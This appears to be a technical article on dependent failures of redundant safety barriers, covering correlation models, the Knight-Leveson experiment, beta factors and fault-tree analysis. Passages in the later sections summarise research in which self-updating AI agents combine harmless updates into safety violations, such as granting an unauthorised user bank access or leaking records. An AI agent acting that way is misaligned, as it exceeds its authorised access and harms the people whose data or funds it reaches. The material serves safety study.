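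The last row is the worst case, in which the scanner fails only when the detector has also failed. The probability of joint failure is then 0.001, the scanner's own failure probability, because two barriers cannot fail together more often than the more reliable one fails. This limits r to about 0.315 for these two devices. A measured correlation of 0.3 is therefore close to the maximum, though an engineer might read it as "moderate" because the scale normally runs to 1. At that correlation, the scanner would miss about 1 in 10 of the people whom the detector had already missed, nearly a hundred times its overall failure rate.

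The formula covers only two barriers, and applying it to each pair does not determine how often three will fail together. Even if the detector, scanner and supervisor are uncorrelated in every pair, the supervisor could fail on all ten of the demands per million that defeat both the detector and the scanner. The accident rate would then be ten per million, instead of the one per million expected if all three failed independently.

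Measuring joint failures directly is slow. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that all three barriers fail together on fewer than one demand in a million, the engineers would need about three million demands without a joint failure, which takes more than eight years at a thousand demands a day. By then they would have tested the vehicle as a whole and would not need to multiply the barriers' separate failure rates. They can save time by staging situations that the detector is known to miss and testing the scanner on those, but the accuracy of the result then depends on their guess about how often each situation arises.

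Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, treat validating independence as a version of a familiar problem, that nobody can test a very reliable system for long enough. The target for an airliner's critical systems is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and testing to that level would take around 115,000 years. They accept that diverse components generally make a system more reliable, but call it naive to multiply two failure probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and claim 1 in 100 million. Butler and Finelli, at NASA, had earlier reached a similar view in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They judged that experiments could not justify assuming independence at such levels of reliability, and that the arguments for it were too weak for engineers to adopt it as an axiom.

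### Why separately built programs fail together

Even when two teams build their barriers separately, with no shared parts and no contact, the barriers usually do not fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in 1985 with a model based on the observation that some demands are harder than others for everyone. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) summarises and applies this model.

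Let θ(x) be the difficulty of demand x, meaning the probability that a program from a randomly chosen team fails on it. The teams work separately, so on that particular demand two programs fail together with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all demands, a single program fails with probability E[θ], and two programs fail together with probability

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term on the right is the product of the two programs' average failure probabilities. The variance of the difficulty, which is never negative, is added to this product. Two separately developed programs therefore fail independently only if every demand is equally difficult. Otherwise, they fail together more often than the product predicts.

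Suppose two teams each build a person detector for the warehouse. Fog from the cold store affects 1 demand in 100. Each detector fails on half of the foggy demands and on 0.5 per cent of the others, and within each kind of demand the two fail independently. Out of a million demands, each detector fails on 9,950, so multiplying their failure rates gives a prediction of 99 joint failures. But both detectors fail on a quarter of the 10,000 foggy demands, which is 2,500 joint failures, and the other demands add about 25. Although neither team did anything wrong, the detectors fail together about 25 times as often as predicted, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25.

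If the engineers know about the fog, they can split the event tree into foggy and clear demands and multiply the barriers' failure probabilities within each branch. This gives the right answer here, but it cannot account for sources of difficulty that nobody has identified, and a learned detector is likely to have many of those.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods, for whom different demands may be hard. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and the probability of joint failure becomes

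E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, the covariance can be negative. For example, a designer might replace one of the detectors with a radar that fails on half of the demands near metal shelving and on 0.5 per cent of all others, including those in fog. If demands near shelving also make up 1 in 100, and none of them are foggy, the radar is exactly as reliable overall as the detector it replaces. Yet the pair now fail together on only about 75 demands in a million, compared with the 99 predicted by multiplying their failure probabilities. Choosing a second barrier that is strong where the existing one is weak can therefore lead to fewer joint failures than independence would.

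Both models assume that the teams work as if they had been drawn independently at random. *The Multiple Facets of Software Diversity* (2014), a survey of the field, notes that Salako and Strigini have questioned this assumption. Teams under one management may receive the same clarification of an ambiguous requirement or hire from the same small pool of specialists. Any dependence this creates adds to the effect of difficulty.

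Almeida and colleagues tested the models on thousands of programs people had submitted to an online programming site, and on thousands more that 14 AI models wrote for the same three tasks. They counted a pair of programs as failing only when both failed, and measured how much more reliable the pair was than its members. On one task, a calculation about number sequences, programs that fail on average 1 time in 10,000 would be 10,000 times more reliable in pairs if they failed independently. Pairs of human-written programs were 168 times more reliable, pairs of AI-written programs about 3,300 times, and pairs with one of each about 6,300 times.

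Mixing worked partly because many inputs that were hard for the human-written programs were easy for programs from the commercial AI models. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs, the human-written programs failed about 43 per cent of the time and the AI programs only about 2.5 per cent. In some of the mixed pools the failures were even negatively correlated, as Littlewood and Miller's model allows. But on another task, where programs failed 1 time in 100,000, mixed pairs improved reliability by a factor of only about 400, whereas independent failures would have given a factor of 100,000. Almeida and colleagues warn that the figures for the most reliable programs are unstable, since a single remaining fault can dominate a small pool. Diversity helped in most of their comparisons, but nobody could have predicted by how much from the programs' individual failure rates.

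### The Knight and Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence predates all of this work on AI. In the early 1980s engineers were adopting N-version programming, in which several teams each write their own version of a program and a voter takes the majority's answer. The Airbus A310 used paired programs to control its slats and flaps. Railway signals around Gothenburg, Sweden, turned red if two programs disagreed. Some proponents argued that voting would allow each version to be less reliable, and less thoroughly tested, than a program working alone. That argument depended on the versions failing independently, which nobody had rigorously tested.

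In 1986, Knight and Leveson published a test of whether separately written programs fail independently, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave one specification to students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine and told them not to discuss the work with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, producing 241 true-or-false results for each input. Twenty-seven programs passed an acceptance test of 200 inputs. Each program was given a different set of inputs so that the test would not filter out the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already passed several million tests.

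The programs were individually very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 input in 100. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 inputs with multiple failures. The difference was about a hundred standard deviations, too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

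Roughly half of all the faults in Knight and Leveson's experiment involved two or more programs. These common faults came from mistakes in the geometric calculations. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the programs' limited precision. More than one tested whether three points lay on a line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Sharing a university did not explain the overlap, because the common faults that the researchers had traced all involved programs from both universities.

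Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, who had helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson quote the objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics blamed a casual development process and poor testing, noting that the acceptance test used only 200 inputs. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs beforehand and that the acceptance test was only a condition of entry. The programs' average failure probability was 0.0007, far lower than in the critics' own experiments that reported one. Knight and Leveson also cited a separate study by Shimeall and Leveson, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults behind joint failures. A tester may well overlook the same special case as the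 programmer.

Critics also objected that the task was too small to leave room for diversity, since its specification was six pages long, compared with 64 in a later Los Angeles experiment. Knight and Leveson replied that both tasks were small by industrial standards, and that the other specification was longer because it prescribed algorithms, which gave its programmers less freedom. They answered the complaint about student programmers by saying that the critics had used students too.

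The critics' most serious claim was that a more rigorous process had produced different results. The reply to this claim is persuasive. The Los Angeles team had counted identical faults in the programs' text, but programs with different faults can still fail on the same input. The published papers also contained no statistical test of independence. A NASA study of 20 programs, whose researchers included John Kelly, one of the critics, did test for independence and also found dependence.

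The critics had a point about the size of the effect, however. Almeida and colleagues cite later work by Cai and others in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner process greatly reduced the number of joint failures. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied, and never claimed that joint failures would always be ten times the expected number. They wrote that N-version programming might still reach a required reliability with more versions, if the calculation allowed for joint failures.

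Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. It used the original specification and combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the acceptance test. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or the AI tool did not remove the overlap. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

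Ron and colleagues also tried every group of three programs with a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, which they take as strong evidence for the method. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one bad program that accounted for more than half of all the failures. Voting helped much less with shared mistakes. At least one group in twenty still failed on 419 inputs, almost as many as the 429 for a single program at the same point in the ranking. The experiment covers one specification, and each combination produced only one program, so the exact numbers would probably change on a repeat.

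### The beta factor and the common-cause floor

Engineers who work with valves, pumps and sensors seldom have a million tests to analyse. They usually allow for dependence with a single number, the beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause disabling all of its twins as well. If each of two identical components fails with probability p, then a common cause disables both with probability βp, and each fails for reasons of its own with probability (1−β)p. To a close approximation,

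joint failure = βp + ((1−β)p)².

Two identical scanners each fail on 1 demand in 100, with β = 0.05. The common cause contributes 0.0005 to the probability that both fail, and separate failures contribute about 0.00009, for a total of about 0.00059. Multiplying the two scanners' failure probabilities would give only 0.0001. For identical components, this method is nearly the same as setting the correlation in the earlier formula to β, but engineers often find it easier to judge what share of failures has a common cause than to estimate a correlation.

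Analysts can in principle estimate β, the fraction of failures that occur in events disabling the whole redundant set, by counting. If a company's records contain 200 failures of a type of valve, and 10 of those valves failed in such events, β is 10/200, or 0.05. But these events are so rare at any one plant that analysts have to pool records from many plants and decide whether a cause that occurred elsewhere could occur here. They also have to decide whether two valves that failed a week apart from the same corrosion count as one event. Where there are too few records, designers use checklists. The one in IEC 61508 gives points for separation, diversity, staff training, protection from the environment and similar measures, and converts the score into a β between 0.5 and 5 per cent for the electronics that process signals, and between 1 and 10 per cent for sensors and valves. The score is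 based on experience and judgement about what tends to help, not on measurements of how often the equipment in question fails together.

The model also fits some systems poorly. It was made for identical components, so when failure probabilities differ, it is unclear which value to multiply by β. For the vehicle's detector and scanner, 5 per cent of the lower failure probability is 0.00005, while 5 per cent of the geometric mean, which some analysts prefer, is about three times as much. With three or more components, the model also assumes that a common cause disables all of them, although many real causes disable only two. More elaborate models allow for this but have more parameters to estimate.

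Despite its crudeness, the beta-factor model shows clearly how little redundancy can achieve against a common cause. Adding more identical scanners gives these results:

| Number of scanners | Joint failure if independent | Joint failure with β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.00059 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.000501 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.00050001 |

The second scanner is worth having. The third removes most of the remaining risk from separate failures, and after that the company is paying for scanners with no measurable benefit. Adding more scanners cannot reduce the probability that they all fail together below 0.0005, the common-cause share.

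The same limit applies to barriers that differ from one another. Eslamimehr considers a common cause that occurs with probability at most γ, and supposes that the barriers fail independently whenever it is absent. The probability that all of them fail is then at most

γ + (1−γ) × (the product of their failure probabilities when the cause is absent).

The formula allows for the worst case, in which every barrier fails whenever the cause is present. From these assumptions alone, the engineers can show that joint failure is rarer than some target only if γ is below that target, however good the barriers are.

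Suppose that worn brake pads on the warehouse vehicle defeat all three barriers on 1 demand in 100,000, and that the barriers are otherwise independent. The accident rate is then about 11 per million demands, and the worn pads cause 10 of those. Adding a fourth barrier that fails only 1 time in 100 but relies on the same brakes would lower the rate to about 10. Inspecting the pads often enough to make their failure ten times rarer would lower it to about 2, and would probably cost less.

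For brake pads the floor is physical, since a vehicle without brakes will not stop. Some barriers may still work in fog, so there the formula limits only what the engineers can claim, and better evidence about how each barrier behaves in fog could justify a lower figure. A new barrier can also bring the probability below the floor if the common cause does not affect it. For example, a railing that keeps people out of the aisle works in fog and needs no brakes. Before adding a barrier, designers should ask whether the causes that defeat the others would also defeat it, which may matter more than its own failure rate.

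### A complex channel and a possibly perfect one

In 2012, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby published a way to multiply two probabilities for a pair of channels without assuming that the channels fail independently. It applies when a complex channel, such as a vehicle's main driving software, is backed by one so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that it contains no faults and will never fail on any demand. The simple channel might be a program of a few dozen lines that commands a stop whenever the scanner reports an object within two metres. Engineers who have proved the code correct can't be certain that it is perfect, but they might put the chance that it is imperfect at 1 in 100.

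The argument takes only a few steps. An accident requires both channels to fail on the same demand. The simple channel can fail only if it is imperfect. So the probability that both fail is no greater than the probability that the complex channel fails *and* the simple one is imperfect. Whether the simple channel is imperfect was settled when its developers finished it, and does not vary from one demand to the next. Once we know how often the complex channel fails, learning that the simple one has a fault somewhere tells us nothing more about whether the complex channel will fail on the next demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

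joint failure ≤ (probability that the complex channel fails on a demand) × (probability that the simple channel is imperfect).

If the complex channel fails on 1 demand in 100 and the simple one has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the probability that both fail on a given demand is at most 1 in 10,000. This bound holds even if fog or another shared difficulty would make an imperfect simple channel fail on exactly the demands that defeat the complex one, so the engineers do not need to estimate any correlation between failures.

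Engineers need a credible probability that a program is imperfect, but they cannot get it by counting failures, because a program that has never failed may still contain faults. The figure expresses their confidence in their proofs, reviews and development process. That confidence can make later testing more useful. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for n hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, it has only about an even chance of lasting another n. If engineers were already 95 per cent confident that it contained no faults, the same record supports an expectation of roughly 10n more hours without failure.

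The engineers' doubts about the two channels can also be linked. They do not know either probability exactly, and a reason to doubt one channel, such as a mistaken requirement that both might follow, may also be a reason to doubt the other. Littlewood and Rushby suggest assigning a probability C to the possibility that such a shared doubt is justified, in which case the analyst assumes that both channels fail. The bound becomes C plus (1−C) times the product, the same form as the common-cause formula. With C at 1 in 1,000, the vehicle's bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 11 in 10,000, and proving the simple program more thoroughly will hardly change it.

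The claim of perfection also covers only the simple channel's design. A scanner's lens gets dirty and its motor wears out, so the engineers must add its hardware failures and any failure of the shared brakes to the calculation. They must also keep the channel simple enough for the claim to be believable. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, an AI-controlled drone must stay inside a set region of airspace, and a conventional navigation system can detect a breach and take over. A guard that must recognise pedestrians is harder to treat this way, because it usually needs a learned component, and nobody knows how to show that such a component is probably free of faults. The warehouse program avoids this problem by stopping for everything within two metres, including crates.

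## How the number of cases grows with each barrier

Most calculations so far concern two or three barriers, few enough that an engineer can examine every way they could fail together. Large plants and AI agents have many more parts. How much work each new barrier adds depends on what the engineer has to count, and the possible counts are easy to confuse.

| What the engineer counts | Formula for n barriers | n = 3 | n = 10 | n = 20 |
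|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | n(n−1)/2 | 3 | 45 | 190 |
| Groups of two or more | 2ⁿ − n − 1 | 4 | 1,013 | 1,048,555 |
| States, if each barrier works or has failed | 2ⁿ | 8 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| States, if each barrier has four | 4ⁿ | 64 | 1,048,576 | about 1.1 × 10¹² |
| Orders in which all the barriers can fail | n! | 6 | 3,628,800 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

Pairs matter when engineers check whether two barriers share a cable or can send conflicting commands. The warehouse vehicle has three barriers and therefore three pairs. A common cause such as fog may also affect all three barriers together, which makes four groups of two or more. The vehicle's eight states are the failures of these four groups, the three single failures, and the state in which every barrier works. For twenty barriers, "a million interactions" is roughly right as a count of groups or states, but there are only 190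 pairs.

The number of groups also determines how much information is needed to describe dependence fully. If barriers can depend on one another in any way, engineers need the failure probability of each barrier and, for each group of two or more, the probability that all its members fail together. For ten barriers, that is 1,023 probabilities. If the barriers are independent, the ten individual failure probabilities are enough, which helps explain why it is so tempting to assume independence.

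A barrier may also fail in several ways. The vehicle's scanner can work, miss an obstacle, respond too late, or stop the vehicle unnecessarily. If every barrier has four states, ten barriers have as many combinations as twenty barriers that either work or fail.

The order of failures matters when it changes the harm they cause. Suppose the supervisor's screen displays a warning when the scanner breaks. If the scanner breaks before the link to the control room, the supervisor sees the warning and takes the vehicle out of service. If the link breaks first, the warning never arrives and the vehicle keeps running with both broken. The n! in the table counts only sequences in which every barrier fails. If any number of barriers may fail, in any order, ten barriers have 9,864,101 possible sequences, including the one in which nothing fails.

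At one simulated test per second, a computer needs 17 minutes to test all 1,024 combined states of ten two-state barriers, and 12 days to test those of twenty. With four states per barrier, twenty barriers would take about 35,000 years. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more two-state barriers in the same time. Formal proofs are subject to the same growth, which computer scientists call state explosion.

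### Hazards that need three things at once

Checking just individual barriers and pairs reduces the number of checks for ten barriers from 1,023 to 55, but it misses any hazard that arises only when three or more barriers combine.

Suppose the warehouse keeps a list of fixtures, such as pillars. Surveyors enter them by hand and the supervisor approves each entry. The engineers then make three changes:

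- The scanner no longer stops the vehicle for anything on the list.
- The detector adds any object that has stood still for a minute.
- New entries take effect without the supervisor's approval.

Each change is harmless alone, and so is each pair. If the scanner uses the list and the detector adds to it, the supervisor still rejects an entry for a worker who is standing still. If the detector adds entries without approval but the scanner ignores the list, the vehicle still stops. If the scanner uses the list and entries no longer need approval, the list still contains only the surveyors' pillars. With all three changes, a worker who stands still for a minute to count stock is listed as a fixture, and the scanner no longer stops the vehicle for that person. An engineer who tested the old vehicle, each change alone and each pair of changes would have run seven tests without finding the problem.

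Checking every group of three as well would add 120 checks for ten barriers, and would still miss a hazard that needs four conditions.

In *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found hazards of this kind in AI agents. An agent consists of a language model and the software around it, called a harness, which includes its memory, instructions and tools. Some agents update their harness from experience. In one example, one update adds Bob to a group of authorised users, and another adds a bank account to those the group can use. Either update alone is safe, but together they give Bob access to the account.

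The team tested updates in threes, running the agent with none of them, each one, each pair and all three. A trio counted only if the agent stayed safe and still did its task in all seven configurations with fewer than three updates. In a simulated bank, all three updates together caused a safety violation in 15 of 138 such trios. In a second set of tests, covering ten kinds of agent in fields such as law and medicine, they did so in 3 of 578.

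These rates do not measure how often agents in use fail this way, and Zhang and colleagues did not set out to estimate that. The bank trios all used the same memory update and new tool, combined with nine updates to the instructions and 60 variants of one request about a refund, so the 15 failures may have only a few distinct causes. The updates also changed parts of an agent, not barriers around it. Still, even one genuine failure shows that safe pairs do not guarantee a safe trio.

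### What one new or changed barrier reopens

Adding an eleventh barrier to a system of ten creates 1,023 new groups, ten of them pairs, because the new barrier can combine with any selection of the existing ones. The number of possible states, with each barrier either working or failed, doubles to 2,048.

Changing a barrier can also reopen many cases. Ten barriers form 1,013 groups of two or more, and each barrier belongs to 511 of them. When engineers replace the scanner, they can no longer rely on their results for those 511 groups, which they obtained with the old one.

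The remaining 502 groups do not include the scanner, but their results hold only if the new scanner affects the other barriers as the old one did when working. A new laser that dazzles the detector's camera would change how the vehicle behaves even when nothing is broken, so the engineers would have to reconsider all 1,024 states. Uber feared this kind of interference between its radars and Volvo's.

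An agent that learns from experience can change after every task, whereas a plant may keep the same valve for years. Zhang and colleagues count the combinations for an agent with three kinds of component, namely memory, instructions and tools. If there are n items of each kind and a combination takes at most one of each, there are 3n² combinations of two items and n³ of three. With n = 10, the total is 1,300. A new memory can then combine with any of the ten instructions or none, and any of the ten tools or none. Excluding the case where it combines with nothing, it adds 11 × 11 − 1, or 120, combinations.

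This count grows much more slowly than 2ⁿ because it allows only one item of each kind at a time. But an agent may recall several memories for one task. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Yan and others in which individually harmless experiences made an agent less safe when it used them together. If any combination of the thirty items could be active at once, they would form more than a billion groups of two or more, and each further item would roughly double that number.

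Retesting the whole agent after every update may miss dangerous combinations. Two items may sit in the harness for weeks before a request makes the agent use both, and until then the agent can pass every test.

### Spera's theorem about combined capabilities

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) formally proves that safe parts can make an unsafe whole. It concerns the capabilities of AI systems, such as searching for flights or querying a database, rather than barriers. Under each rule in its model, an agent with certain capabilities also gains another. Some capabilities are forbidden, and a set of capabilities is safe if applying the rules repeatedly never produces a forbidden one.

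The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and the rule that u₁ and u₂ together produce f, which is forbidden. For example, u₁ might be reading customer records, u₂ sending messages outside the company, and f leaking the records. An agent with only u₁ is safe, and so is an agent with only u₂, but if they work together, they can reach f.

This can happen only if some rule requires two or more capabilities at once. If every rule needed just one, anything the combined agents could reach would already be within reach of one of them. Spera admits that the mathematics is simple and that logicians and security researchers already knew of similar effects. The theorem refutes the claim that safe components always make a safe system, but it does not establish how often real combinations are dangerous.

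Spera examined 900 records of AI systems using several tools and found at least one joint requirement in 383 of them (42.6 per cent). The share was 47.4 per cent in ToolBench G3 and 36.5 per cent in TaskBench DAG, both public collections. For ToolBench, a program inferred the requirements from the records. Two people also labelled a sample of 50, with an agreement score of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. TaskBench came with diagrams of which tools depend on which.

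One team processed both collections with the same method, and a planned repeat on two others was still pending when the paper appeared. Agreement between two people also does not rule out a systematic error in the program. More importantly, most joint requirements are harmless, like the one in Spera's example of a travel assistant, where booking a flight requires both a price and a visa check. The 42.6 per cent is the share of records with any joint requirement, so it should not be read as a rate of unsafe combinations.

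Spera also shows that every subset of a safe set is safe, which is correct and useful. In this model, gaining a capability never removes another, so a subset cannot reach anything that the full set cannot. A set is therefore unsafe exactly when it contains a "minimal unsafe set", meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one member is removed. Minimal unsafe sets correspond to the minimal cut sets of a fault tree, with capabilities in place of failures.

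Two of the paper's other theorems fail when checked. One claims that the number of reachable capabilities is submodular, meaning that a new capability adds no more to a set than it would to a smaller set within it. Spera's own three-capability example contradicts this. Adding u₂ to the empty set makes one capability reachable, u₂ itself, but adding it to a set containing only u₁ makes two more reachable, u₂ and f.

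The error matters because Spera uses submodularity to justify choosing capabilities one at a time, always taking the one that adds most. This procedure can miss two capabilities that add almost nothing separately but unlock a hundred others together. An inspector who ranked capabilities by what each adds alone could overlook a dangerous pair in the same way.

Spera's other faulty theorem is that deciding whether a given set is minimally unsafe is coNP-complete, which would place the problem among those with no known fast method. The follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), repeats the claim, but a fast method exists. For a set of ten capabilities, the method applies the rules to the whole set and to each of the ten sets left after removing one member. If the whole set is unsafe and the other ten are safe, the whole set is minimally unsafe, because every smaller subset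 lies inside one of those ten. Spera's own algorithm does each of these eleven calculations quickly. The theorem could therefore be true only if P = NP, that is, if computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, which most computer scientists doubt.

The number of minimal unsafe sets can become unmanageable. None of them can contain another, so by a theorem Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928, there can be at most 252 of them for ten elements and 184,756 for twenty. A ten-element system reaches the limit of 252 if any five of its elements together cause the hazard but no four do. The complete list may be too long for anyone to review, even though each set is easy to check.

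These calculations also assume a complete written list of the rules, which engineers seldom have. With such a list, a computer can check a combined set without going through its subsets. In the warehouse, nobody had written down that the three changes to the list of fixtures were dangerous together, and someone had to consider all three at once to find that out.

### When growth is mild

The number of cases grows slowly if few barriers can affect one another. Suppose ten barriers protect successive stretches of a conveyor, and each can affect only its immediate neighbours. Engineers then need to examine only unbroken runs of neighbouring barriers, because they can combine separate results for barriers with no link between them. Ten barriers have 45 runs of two or more, and twenty have 190. A single widely shared part can make the number much larger. If nine of the ten barriers rely on the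 tenth for their readings, every group that includes the tenth is linked, and the number rises to 511.

Zhang and colleagues use the same idea to limit the work after an update. Their program keeps a map of which parts of the agent have interacted or plausibly could, and looks for new interactions only near the changed part. In the simulated bank, this took 82 extra test runs per update, compared with 1,200 for a method that retested the whole agent. The program also checked about a third of the agent's actions before they took effect, while the agent was working. Of the 157 pairs of updates the team examined, 2 still caused a violation with the program in place, compared with 22 when nothing was checked, 6 under whole-agent retesting and 1 when every action was checked. The map relies partly on a language model's judgement of which interactions are plausible, so the program can miss an interaction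 that the model judges implausible.

Spera's follow-up paper makes a similar comparison for capabilities. The work of recalculating everything after a change is proportional to the total number of capabilities, while the work of a local update is proportional to the size of the change. The saving disappears when a change affects nearly everything.

Leaving links out of a model also reduces the number of cases, but the links remain in the plant. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures*, the agency's risk models usually group only redundant components within one system. Valves, circuit breakers and fans in different systems may share a manufacturer or a maintenance routine, but groups covering them all would be too large and complex for existing methods, and there are few data on failures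 in large groups. The models therefore omit such groups, which the NRC acknowledges is "nonconservative", meaning it can make the risk look too low.

Overlapping common-cause groups can cause a model to count the same failure more than once. The models for one site with five diesel generators contained seven such groups. The NRC recommends keeping one group in each reactor's model.

Engineers can also reduce the count by treating components as interchangeable. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) describes the "basic parameter model", which uses k numbers for k components. One number covers failures of exactly one component, another covers failures of exactly two, and so on, regardless of which components fail. Ten components need ten numbers instead of 1,023. The model does not record where the dependence comes from. It suits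 ten similar pumps much better than a detector, a scanner and a human supervisor.

The growing number of cases is also easier to manage when a further failure can only make the system less safe. If the warehouse vehicle stops in time when both the detector and the supervisor have failed, it will also stop in time when either or both are working. In a system of ten barriers, one successful test with seven of them disabled covers all 128 combinations of those seven working or failed. If a test shows that the same system is unsafe when only the scanner has failed, the system is unsafe in all 512 states in which the scanner has failed. Fault trees made only of AND and OR gates rely on the assumption that a further failure never makes an unsafe system safe.

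When barriers conflict, a successful test with one barrier off may not cover the system with that barrier on. For example, if the detector can cancel the scanner's stops for crates, the vehicle may be safer with the detector unplugged.

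## Ways to examine fewer cases

Ten barriers that each either work or fail have 1,024 combined states, and engineers rarely examine them all. Fault-tree analysts keep only the smallest sets of failures that cause the accident. Nuclear risk analysts treat similar components as interchangeable, so they need fewer probabilities. Software testers choose a small set of tests that includes every small combination of settings at least once.

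### Minimal cut sets

Suppose one power unit on the warehouse vehicle supplies the detector's computer, the scanner and the radio link to the supervisor, while the drive motor has its own battery. If the power unit fails, the vehicle keeps moving without a working barrier. Assume this happens on 1 demand in 100,000.

The analysis starts from a fault tree. The vehicle loses a barrier if that barrier fails or if the power unit fails, and an injury requires the loss of all three barriers. A program lists every way of choosing one cause for each barrier, which gives eight combinations. One consists of separate failures of the detector, the scanner and the supervisor. The other seven include the power unit, whose failure alone disables all three barriers, so the program deletes those that also include another failure. {power unit} and {detector, scanner, supervisor} remain as the two minimal cut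 sets.

The four parts have sixteen possible states, and these two sets cover all nine dangerous ones. Adding the sets' probabilities gives 1 in 100,000 plus 1 in a million, or about 1.1 accidents per 100,000 demands. This is eleven times the product of the three barriers' failure probabilities, the same result as for the worn brake pads. The list also shows what to improve. A separate, reliable battery for the supervisor's link would replace {power unit} with {power unit, supervisor} and reduce the total to about 2 accidents per million demands.

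An analyst can also list the smallest sets of parts that prevent the accident as long as they keep working. *BFL* (2022), which presents a formal language for questions about fault trees, defines these as minimal path sets. The vehicle has three, each made up of the power unit and one barrier. Before taking a barrier out of service, an operator can check which path sets would remain.

### Sums that are too high and cut-offs that are too low

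Adding the probabilities of cut sets counts a demand twice if two sets occur during it. This hardly matters when failures are rare, but Epstein and Rauzy (2010) give an example in *Can We Trust PSA?* where it does. A system has six components, each of which fails with probability 0.1, and the system fails if any three of them fail. It has 20 minimal cut sets, each with probability 0.001, so the sum is 0.02, while the true probability of system failure is 0.01585.

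Many programs use a slightly tighter formula, the min-cut upper bound, which multiplies the probabilities that each set does *not* occur and subtracts the result from 1. In this example it gives 0.0198, which is hardly better. The formula treats the 20 sets as independent, but they share components, which *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) identifies as the source of the remaining error. According to the *CSA Tutorial* (2026) of EPRI, the American electricity industry's research institute, the double counting is very small for failure probabilities below 1 in 1,000 but can become significant when events with probabilities above 1 in 10 appear in many sets. Models of strong earthquakes contain many such events, because strong earthquakes make many components likely to fail at once. Boufenar and Merrouche (2025) therefore recommend more exact methods for these models.

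A large plant model can have far more minimal cut sets than a computer can list, so the program discards any set whose probability falls below a chosen cut-off. This makes the risk estimate too low, whereas an overestimate would at least err on the side of caution. Epstein and Rauzy show how discarded sets that each look negligible can add up. If the program keeps a thousand sets with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each and discards a million with a probability of 10⁻¹¹ each, the discarded sets add up to ten times as much as the kept ones.

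A cut-off is even more dangerous when the small probabilities were calculated by assuming independence. Suppose the warehouse analyst sets the cut-off at 5 in a million. The program discards {detector, scanner, supervisor} because it calculates the set's probability as 1 in a million. But if the supervisor relies on the detector for a picture, and so misses everyone the detector misses, the true probability is 1 in 100,000, as high as the power unit's. If the analyst corrects for this dependence afterwards, the set will already be missing from the list.

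Nuclear analysts face this problem with operators' mistakes, because a crew that has misread one alarm is more likely to misread the next. To deal with it, they set the probabilities of linked mistakes very high, often at 1, while the program generates the list, and put in realistic values afterwards. This leaves far more sets above the cut-off. In a model with more than a hundred operator actions, there can be too many for an ordinary computer to handle.

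### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram gives the exact probability without listing cut sets. It takes the parts in a fixed order and branches on whether each has failed, until the outcome is settled. For the vehicle, the diagram starts with the power unit. If the unit has failed, the outcome is an accident. If it works, the diagram continues to the detector, then the scanner, then the supervisor, and reaches "no accident" as soon as one of them works. Every demand follows exactly one path, so the probabilities of the paths add up without double counting:

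0.00001 + 0.99999 × 0.000001 = 0.00001099999.

The simple sum gave 0.000011, and the difference is too small to notice. But for Epstein and Rauzy's six components, the diagram gives 0.01585 and the sum gives 0.02.

The diagram stays small because it merges branches on which the remaining components affect the outcome in the same way. After checking three of the six components, one needs to know only how many of those three have failed, not which ones. The diagram has 12 branching points, although the six components have 64 possible combinations of states.

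How much merging shrinks the diagram depends on the order in which the parts are checked. For example, a plant might have ten pairs of barriers and suffer an accident if both barriers in any pair fail. A diagram that checks the barriers pair by pair needs 20 branching points. One that checks the first barrier of every pair before any second barrier needs 2,046, because it has to keep track of which first barriers failed. For a complicated plant, a program may find no order that keeps the diagram within the computer's memory. *Analysis of large fault trees based on functional decomposition*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that truncating the diagram is then the only way to finish the analysis, which again raises the question of how large the error is.

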